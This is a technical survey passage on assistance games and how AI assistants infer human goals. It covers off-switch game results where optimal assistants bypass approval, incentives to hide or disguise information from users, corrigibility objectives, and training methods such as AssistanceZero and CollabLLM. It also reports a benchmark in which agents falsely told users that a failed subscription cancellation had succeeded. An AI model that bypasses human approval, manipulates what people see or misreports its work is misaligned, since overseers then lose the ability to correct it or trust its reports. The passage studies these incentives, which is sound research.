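Suppose an assistant installs CUDA, the software that lets programs use a graphics card, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person's best choice is to do nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the team averages 0.5, so the optimal assistant turns logging on even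 though this reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies never uses an interfering action.

In the next example, the assistant does have private information. The person asks for a list of ten CUDA versions and sees which are available, but only the assistant sees which are compatible with the other software. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. The team earns 1 if the person picks a version that is both available and compatible, and there is always at least one. If all such situations are equally likely, a person who sees the full list succeeds about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the person always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game uses interfering actions.

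Each removal gives the person less information if they don't know why the assistant made it. But if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list shows them which versions are compatible, and the full list doesn't. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and assume that the person knows the assistant's policy. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. If a more informative policy with the same effects exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the person can ignore the extra information and act as before.

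This theorem still allows the assistant to overwrite individual observations, for example by replacing a thermometer's reading with an estimate of the temperature. A person who knows the assistant's policy can interpret the number correctly, but someone who takes it for a sensor reading may not.

### Interference with imperfect partners

There are two other incentives to interfere, and both arise when the human doesn't play their half of an optimal pair.

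The first concerns people who always choose what they like best at the moment. Suppose a person picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks one for another job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. The assistant knows neither preference. Both computers now on offer are CPU machines, of different brands, but the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine. The preferred brand is worth 1 now, and the preferred type is worth 10 later. If all combinations of preferences are equally likely, the averages are:

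| What the assistant shows | How the person chooses | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true specifications | By brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One machine disguised as a GPU machine | By type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The true specifications | The first machine if they prefer GPUs, the second if they prefer CPUs | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The honest policy in the last row performs as well as disguising a machine, but it requires the person to use their choice as a code that nobody has explained to them. If the person picks what they like, the assistant's best response is to disguise a machine. The disguise also counts as interference at the level of whole policies. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't remove the incentive to disguise, because the person holds the missing information.

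The second incentive comes from human error, and it can arise even if neither party has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two flags for a command. One flag is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual shows which flag is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of human error, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(k·v). Here v is the option's expected value, and a larger k means fewer errors.

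With k = 1, a person who has read the manual picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. A person who has read the summary expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks the wrong one about 2% of the time. The average reward is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the optimal assistant withholds the manual. With k = 0.5, the manual gives the higher average reward, 3.71 compared with 3.52 for the summary.

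This result depends heavily on the model of error. Few people would choose the worse flag 27% of the time because the difference was small if they had just read which flag was better. An assistant designed around this model might withhold details that real people would use well.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can only hide products, not describe them. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide all but one, which amounts to making the choice itself. For a person who always picks the best-looking product, the exact averages are:

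| Products hidden | Assistant sees none of the second numbers | Assistant sees all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no private information can only make things worse by hiding products. One that sees all the second numbers should hide two or three, because hiding a fourth wastes too much of what the person knows. In the simulations too, the best number of products to hide rose as the assistant could see more.

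### The off switch

Private information also affects whether an assistant should let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't, the robot does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that each party may see only part of the situation.

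In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

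If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell from its request which code it has. On average, running the code is worth −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person approves only on version 2.0, and the team averages 1.

The team does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

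Some optimal assistant always waits if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, while some optimal assistant never waits if the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, an optimal assistant can wait less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always waits for a person who sees only the first digit, and the team averages 1. If the person sees the full version number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. In another example, the assistant waits less when it has less information itself.

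A limited communication channel can also reduce deference. The next table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues, with the payoffs rescaled and one of them raised to break a tie. The person sees which machine it is, the assistant sees the code, and the twelve combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
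| Machine 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

- **No messages:** the assistant always waits. The person approves only on machine 4, and the team averages 5.
- **Two possible messages:** the assistant uses them to tell the person whether it has A or B, and runs C without asking. The average is 6.58. If it also waited with C, two of the codes would have to share a message, and the average would be at most 6.5.
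- **Three possible messages:** the assistant can always name the code, so it always waits again, and the average is 6.92.

Garber and colleagues show that adding a single message can take an optimal assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Bypassing the off switch raises the shared payoff in all these examples. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. In that case, an assistant that doesn't ask also misses a chance to be corrected.

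Finding the best pair of policies in this game is NP-complete, because each party decides only once. In the proof, each party sees one node of a network, and acting earns points only if the two nodes are linked. Acting when both see the same node loses an enormous number of points. The best pair of policies therefore divides the nodes into two groups with as many links between them as possible, and finding such a division is a standard NP-complete problem.

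Planning is easy for a person who ignores what a request reveals, but more information can then make the team worse off. In one example, the team's average result falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when such a person learns to distinguish two situations, so the assistant would do better to prevent them from learning the difference.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies repeated requests that carry a penalty. In one case, the AI asks only when the world is in a state where some people would want its action stopped. One request reveals that state, and from the next round on, those people stop the action whenever the AI asks.

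### Making the assistant wait

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant objectives besides the shared payoff. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that in a single round such an assistant always waits, whatever each party has seen.

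The result follows almost directly from the first score, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else. In the file-deletion game, always waiting lowers the team's average from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant can't tell the person which code it has. If the assistant can tell them, the person approves only when the code suits the operating system, and the average rises to 2.

Waiting for approval doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an assistant can accept every correction and still do harm on average. The guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the person refuses whenever their evidence favours refusal, and that switching the assistant off is not itself harmful on average.

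Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in the learned scores, but its conditions are restrictive. One safety margin, which is smaller than the fourth weight, must exceed 2W · β/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor and W is at least the sum of the first four weights. The fourth weight is the smallest of these, so W is more than four times the fourth weight, and the condition can hold only if β is below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for at most about 1% of an immediate one, far too little for planning a long task.

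### What language changes

If the parties can freely send each other messages containing everything they know, planning is PSPACE-complete, as it is for any team with such communication. These messages also remove some of the assistant's incentives to interfere. For example, the assistant can say which versions are compatible instead of removing some from the list, and it can ask about a preference instead of disguising a computer.

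Even when the two can communicate, the assistant still has an incentive to simplify things for an error-prone person, because that incentive doesn't come from private information. Nor is being able to communicate enough to determine whether the assistant should defer. If the assistant can share all it knows, some optimal assistant always defers to the person, but if the person can share all they know, some optimal assistant never does.

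An assistant can take in far more than a person has time to read. Emmons and colleagues give the example of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process two million tokens, or about 16 novels, at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read that much. The assistant therefore has to summarize, and a summary is a limited channel, like the two messages that made the assistant wait less. Reading the summary also takes effort, which acts as a penalty on messages, and planning with such a penalty is again NEXP-complete.

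Messages also work best if both parties start from the same assumptions. Assistance games guarantee this by giving the human and the assistant the same starting distribution P₀. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages two agents need before their estimates of some quantity differ by at most ε with probability 1 − δ. If they start with the same beliefs, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however many states the task has. If they don't, Nayebi's protocol needs on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. For a task with 30 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a billion messages instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound, so agreement on a familiar task could come much sooner. But noisy messages and limited computing power add exponential slowdowns.

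The theorems about communication also assume that the assistant accurately reports what it has seen. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that had to cancel a subscription on a website that obstructed them with surveys and special offers. The agents failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those they told the user that they had succeeded. Seven models, all with open weights, made these false reports, and one with only 0.8 billion parameters made 108 of them, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants. A user who believes such a report has no reason to check and keeps paying for the subscription.

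## Training an assistant at scale against a fixed human model

Most people who build assistants fix a human model, a rule that predicts what a person will do in each situation, and look only for the assistant's best response to it. The planner then has to choose one policy instead of an optimal pair, but the assistant still has to work out the person's goal.

### The human as part of the environment

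Shah and co-authors showed in 2020 that finding a best response in an assistance game amounts to solving a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the only actions are the assistant's. The human model πᴴ becomes part of the transition probabilities, which average over what the person might do:

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ_aᴴ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

When the person takes action aᴴ, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the human model's probability of that action, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The assistant also uses the human model to predict how the person will react to help. A fixed model can still react, for example by undoing a bad suggestion, but it always follows the same rule.

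If the person and the assistant also see different parts of the world, fixing the person's policy lowers the complexity class from NEXP to PSPACE, as long as the human model needs little memory. If only the goal is hidden, finding the optimal pair of policies is already in PSPACE, so the class stays the same.

The complexity also stays the same for some very simple worlds. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies hidden-goal MDPs, in which a person with a known policy takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. Planning for the assistant is PSPACE-complete even if every action is deterministic. Deterministic actions would lower the class to NP-complete for POMDPs in general, but they don't help here because the person's choices can be random. The proof uses the same kind of hidden-clause game that shows assistance games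 to be PSPACE-hard, except that here the person makes the random moves. The assistant learns nothing about the goal from these moves until the game is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with the ones a real assistant is likely to meet.

### When a simple assistant does well

Fern and colleagues therefore looked for a friendlier class of problems. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant offers to help with one particular action before each of the person's turns, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The person accepts whenever that action suits the goal, and each accepted offer earns 1. A wrong offer does no harm, and the person can manage without help. Even so, planning is easy only under further conditions:

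| Problem | What the planner optimizes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP, certain results | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, random results | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, certain results, a fixed limit on how many actions suit a goal at each point | Wrong offers in the worst case | NP-complete |
| Helper actions, certain results, only one suitable action for each goal at each point | Wrong offers in the worst case | Polynomial time |

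In every helper-action MDP, a simple rule nevertheless guarantees that each wrong offer rules out at least half of the goals the person might still have. The assistant lists the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far and offers the action that suits the most of them. If the offer suited at least half of the goals, the refusal eliminates those. If it suited fewer than half, whatever the person did instead suited no more goals than the offer did, so fewer than half are left.

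With 1,024 folders, the assistant therefore makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 wrong suggestions before it knows the destination. If it also knows how often people use each folder, the average number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of that distribution. This entropy is about 6 if one folder accounts for half of all visits and the others share the rest equally. No assistant can do much better on every problem, since in some problems every policy makes at least half of log₂ |Θ| wrong suggestions on average.

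If a person is building a house out of blocks and there are 10^400 possible designs, the same bound would allow about 1,330 wrong offers. A whole house takes only about 250 actions, so the bound would guarantee nothing, and a wrongly placed block does do harm.

For harder problems, Fern and colleagues recommend that the assistant first update its probabilities for the person's possible goals and then choose an action with little or no look-ahead. They argue that people's ordinary actions often reveal their goals quickly, so the assistant seldom needs to act just to gain information. In their experiments, deeper search improved the results slightly but took much more computation.

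### What a fixed human model gives up

The human policy limits how well a best response to it can do. If the person never pushes the table, the robot's best response earns nothing. In the paperclip game, however, a robot that responds optimally to a person who ignores it averages 69.0 points over all values of θ, almost as many as the optimal pair's 69.3. Telling which of these cases a new problem resembles requires some estimate of what the optimal pair would earn.

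Fixing the human model also prevents the two sides from adapting to each other. When both policies can change, teaching may appear without a direct reward for it. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural networks trained together on an assistance game developed ways to share information, ask for it and answer questions. An assistant trained against a fixed model can learn to ask questions only if the model answers them, and it can't establish a new convention, even one that would help both sides. Real people adapt over time, and then they no longer behave like the model.

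### A building game with 10^400 goals

The largest test of this approach on an explicit assistance game is in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person could see, and the two could not talk. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. At each step, each player can wait, move, place a block or break one. That gives each player more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

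The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken. A correct action earns 1, and one that someone will have to undo loses 1. People built the houses for an earlier project, and the assistants were always tested on houses they had not seen in training. Earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Here there are about 10^400, but they follow patterns, such as walls that tend to be straight and roofs that tend to match. An assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, with hardly any knowledge of the blueprint, but it needs a lot for the final decorations.

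### Why the standard method learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with a fixed human model that imitated recorded players. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that tries actions in simulation and makes an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but built 0.0% of the house when it could not.

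The assistant gains points by building only if it is right more often than it is wrong, and at the start of training it is nearly always wrong. Waiting scores 0, which is better than losing points. To get past this stage, the assistant would have to learn to guess the blueprint and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a single reward signal. That signal is very noisy because it includes the reward from the human's actions and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

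Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With these changes, the assistant built 7.2% of the house. However, an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks no longer shares the person's reward, so it is no longer playing the assistance game.

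### Four predictions and a tree search

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting, as Fern and colleagues had recommended. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, so it can calculate what follows from any move. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn a reward, because both depend on the blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict them. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

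- The policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every location in the grid, a probability for each type of block in the blueprint.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible continuations and gradually builds a tree of them:

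1. Starting from the current history, pick an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the human-action head.
3. Work out the new state of the blocks, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Apply the network to it and use the value head's estimate for everything after that point.
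5. Update the averages for every action along the path.

After 100 simulations, the assistant picks an action, favouring those it tried most often. The policy head then learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns from the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the person's actual actions and the actual blueprint, which is available from the simulator afterwards.

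The goal head replaces an exact belief, which would need a probability for each of 10^400 houses, with 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. These numbers leave out correlations between locations, such as the fact that a wall is either all wood or all stone. The omission doesn't affect the expected reward for the next block, which depends only on the probabilities at that block's location. The correlations matter once new evidence arrives, and the network can account for them by making new predictions from the longer history.

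| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with all adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when tested | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the search matters during training but is not needed afterwards, because the policy head has learned from its results. The finished assistant therefore takes little compute to run. Memory is essential for AssistanceZero, which made slightly more wrong changes than right ones without it, although PPO did slightly better without memory. Another safeguard keeps the goal head from drifting towards the houses it has seen most recently. In a separate set of tests, removing this safeguard reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%.

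### Choosing the human model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses by maximizing reward, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people who built 18 houses, nine alone and nine with an experienced player helping. One of these models learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted ones and one from both. The last three used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search but starts from an imitation model's probabilities, so that it plans ahead without straying far from what people do.

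The next table shows the two reward-based models and the two that used all the recordings. The prediction error is the cross-entropy on people building alone, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to what they did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
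| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build too fast and predict people badly. Pure imitation predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, because small errors accumulate. One misplaced block leads to a situation that no recorded player was ever in, so the model has no example to imitate. Planning helps the model recover, but its strength has to be right. Of the three strengths Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the strongest made the model build faster than people and the weakest made it build more slowly.

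They also trained an assistant against each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. They chose the piKL model based on all the recordings.

In the formal version of the game, the human's policy depends only on the state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But an optimal human policy may also need to depend on the assistant's belief. Suppose a person with four equally likely goals can flash a red or green light twice before the assistant acts, and nothing in the state records the first flash or the time. A person who tracks the assistant's belief can use the two flashes to identify any of the four goals. If the person's choice depends only on the state and the goal, the chance of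 red is the same for both flashes, and the assistant can identify the goal correctly at most 62.5% of the time.

The imitation models in the experiments do have memory, because memory made their predictions more accurate. They could therefore learn to imitate any teaching that the five recorded people did. But the planning part of piKL assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it never chooses an action for what the assistant might learn from it.

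### Comparison with imitation, and with people

Most commercial assistants begin by imitating text that people wrote. Laidlaw and colleagues built a counterpart in Minecraft. They trained a network to predict the human model's actions in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the experienced helper. Working with the piKL model, which is a better builder than the imitation model in the earlier tests, the assistants scored as follows:

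| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model 66 actions, or 27%, and the fine-tuned assistant saved it 4. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the best use of them. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people also rate an assistant's responses, because it is hard to rate a single small action, such as a step to the left.

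Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of help, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. It did this because it treated a person's actions as evidence about the goal, not because anyone had programmed the behaviour.

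### What the Minecraft result shows about tractability

The experiment is good evidence that people can build a useful assistant despite PSPACE-hardness. In the hard cases of Fern and colleagues, the person's actions reveal nothing until the end. In Minecraft, every block is evidence of what the person is building, and a network can learn what houses usually look like. Nobody has proved that this kind of structure makes planning easy, but this game had enough of it for learning to succeed.

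The experiment can't show how close AssistanceZero came to the best response, because nobody knows what the best response would earn. A share of 27% could be nearly all, or less than half, of what an assistant can contribute without seeing the blueprint. The human expert's higher rating suggests there is room to improve. The score of an assistant that could see the blueprint would be an upper bound, but probably a loose one, like the bound for agents who can see the tiger.

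The training objective also gives the assistant almost no reward for learning early what it will need to know near the end of a game. The discount factor of 0.95 makes a reward 90 steps away worth about 1% of an immediate one, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

Even a perfect best response to the piKL model would fall short of the optimal pair, because the model represents a person who expects no help.

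### Language models trained with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a chatbot in this way. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was completed. An assistant that has to succeed over several messages has a reason to ask what the user wants.

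Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use nearly this design. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal g, and the assistant, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sees only the conversation. Ordinary training rewards each reply for how good it looks by itself. Wu and colleagues instead score a reply m by where it leads:

score(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, simulated continuation | g)].

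The reward R combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The simulation stops after a few turns to limit computation, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance. The assistant then learns to prefer replies with higher scores.

The tasks were editing a document, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The next table compares the best-known variant of the method, online DPO, with the same base model when it is simply told to ask questions:

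| Task | Measure | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to the intended text (BLEU, out of 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code | Programs that pass the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarize these gains as an average improvement of 18.5%, but this is a relative increase from low starting scores. Ratings for interactivity rose by 46%, but the training reward included a similar rating, so the task results are better evidence that the assistant understood its users. In an assistance game, asking a question increases the reward only if the answer leads to better help.

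The trained assistant also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Even so, when 201 people wrote documents with either the trained assistant or the base model, those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

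Others have trained assistants on a wider range of tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a set of training environments in which simulated users need help with things like planning a trip or clarifying what they want. A mid-sized open model trained there outperformed proprietary ones. It first had to learn from example conversations, because reinforcement learning could otherwise collapse early.

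How much depends on the simulated user became clearer in 2026. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with 3 billion parameters and varied only the simulator. The simplest was a language model told to play a user. Two others made the role-play more realistic, and a fourth learned from what real users had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Suh and colleagues measured how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users:

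| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with assigned personalities | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| The same, with a larger simulator | 75.0% |

WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. A study with 283 people avoids this problem. In it, the assistant trained on simple role-play won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. Role-play training did increase the assistant's reward with its own simulated user, but it taught the assistant to respond to a user who is more predictable than people are.

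The choice of simulator made no significant difference on mathematics and coding, which Suh and colleagues suggest depend mostly on finding the right answer. The gap was largest in creative writing, where users' wishes emerge over the conversation.

Another way to choose and improve simulators is to measure their realism directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that usually rely on a simulated user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes the standard remedy for a mismatch between training and use, which is to train the assistant under the conditions it will meet later, such as users who leave things out.

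### Helping without inferring the goal

A different approach avoids the hidden goal altogether. The assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's next n actions and the resulting state:

empowerment = max I(actions; state after n steps),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If a person can reach four different rooms and every action has a certain result, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If one door is locked, it drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An assistant can tell that unlocking the door helps without knowing where the person wants to go.

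*AvE* (2020) adds the person's empowerment to a robot's ordinary reward. Computing empowerment exactly is feasible only in small worlds, so the method estimates it from random simulated runs. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment as only the influence people have when they act as they usually do. A neural network can learn to estimate this influence.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes code. Writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The method, Empower, takes programs written by people, cuts each off at a random point, and trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by another language model, stays above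 a threshold. If the next four tokens (pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.4, the running product falls from 0.94 to 0.38 at the fourth. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Training with Empower requires no ratings, simulated conversations or search. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred the assistant it produced to a strong baseline. That assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When a language model played the programmer, it solved nearly three times as many problems with Empower as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

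Empower still depends on a human model, the language model it uses to estimate what is predictable, but it never has to plan around a belief about the person's goals. The tradeoff is that it can't give help that requires guessing what the person wants. The Minecraft assistant that predicted the person's next action worked similarly. It built only when it was confident in its prediction, and it contributed 2.3% of the house.

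## Checking what each approximation does to the assistant's behaviour

The methods that scale to real tasks all replace the assistance game with an easier problem by simplifying the model of the person, the set of possible goals, the assumptions about what the assistant will learn later, or the reward. Each simplification tends to cause a particular kind of fault, and developers can check for many of these faults before anyone uses the assistant, with tests that take little effort.

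### Assuming the person acts alone

The simplest human model describes someone who works as if no assistant were there. It leaves out teaching, so the assistant may learn too little from what people do. This is why the robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game always built shape B. Even the most helpful action raised the probability of shape A only from 25% to 40%.

They call this limit the inference ceiling. Suppose n actions are equally good for the true goal, m are equally good for a rival goal, and the person chooses one that suits both. If the prior probabilities of the two goals are b and b′, and the robot assumes that the person never makes mistakes, its new probability for the true goal is

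m·b / (m·b + n·b′).

In the block game, one position suits A and two suit B, so the result is 2b/(1 + b), which is above 1/2 only if b is above 1/3. If the robot starts with b below 1/3, a person who wants A therefore can't get the result above 1/2. Assuming a more careful person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly careful one.

Each ambiguous action multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/n, which is 2 here. In a longer task, a second such action would raise the probability of A from 40% to 57%, so the ceiling would only delay the right inference. But if exactly the same actions are best for both goals, the odds never change.

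Average reward can hide this fault, since a robot that always builds B is right 75% of the time. A better test is to check whether, for every goal and a range of starting beliefs, some human behaviour gets the assistant to pursue that goal.

The repair that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose is one round of best responses:

1. Start with a person who acts alone. If they want B, they choose between the two positions at random.
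2. Work out how a robot that expects this person would respond, allowing for some mistakes by the robot.
3. Work out what a person should do when paired with that robot.
4. Give the real robot the best response to the person in step 3.

In the example, the person and the robot each place one more block. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot in step 2 makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with k = 1. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot does the same 40% of the time. If the person puts one on top, the robot adds another on top 12% of the time. Someone who wants A can expect 0.80 points from placing a block at the side and −0.24 from placing it on top. Someone who wants B can expect 1.20 and 1.76. The person should therefore choose the side for A and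 the top for B, so the robot in step 4 can identify the goal from where the person puts the block.

Without the mistakes in step 2, the robot would always build B, and the person would have no reason to prefer one position over the other. With k = 10, mistakes are so rare that the two positions differ by only 0.04 points. Few people would calculate such a small difference, so in practice the convention has to feel natural to them.

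One round gives an optimal pair of policies if the game is action-separable. A game is action-separable if every goal has its own signal (an action that is best for that goal and no other) and sending the signal loses nothing compared with a team whose robot already knew the goal. A short algorithm can check both conditions. The ladder game fails because it has six tools and only two signals. The paperclip game fails because someone who slightly prefers staples gives up 0.02 points to show how slight the preference is. The Minecraft game fails because it has about 20,000 actions for 10^400 goals.

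### Assuming the person teaches

An assistant that expects teaching can make the opposite mistake and read too much into an action. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it expects no teaching, it lowers that probability to 33%, but if it expects teaching, it concludes that walking on the grass is forbidden.

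Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, wrongly expecting teaching is never better than wrongly expecting none. The proof has two steps. Take a robot that expects no teaching. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with this robot as someone who acts alone. And with someone who acts alone, this robot is the best response, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better. In the block game, if people want A 25% of the time, the average scores are:

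| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects no teaching | 1.5 | 1.5 |
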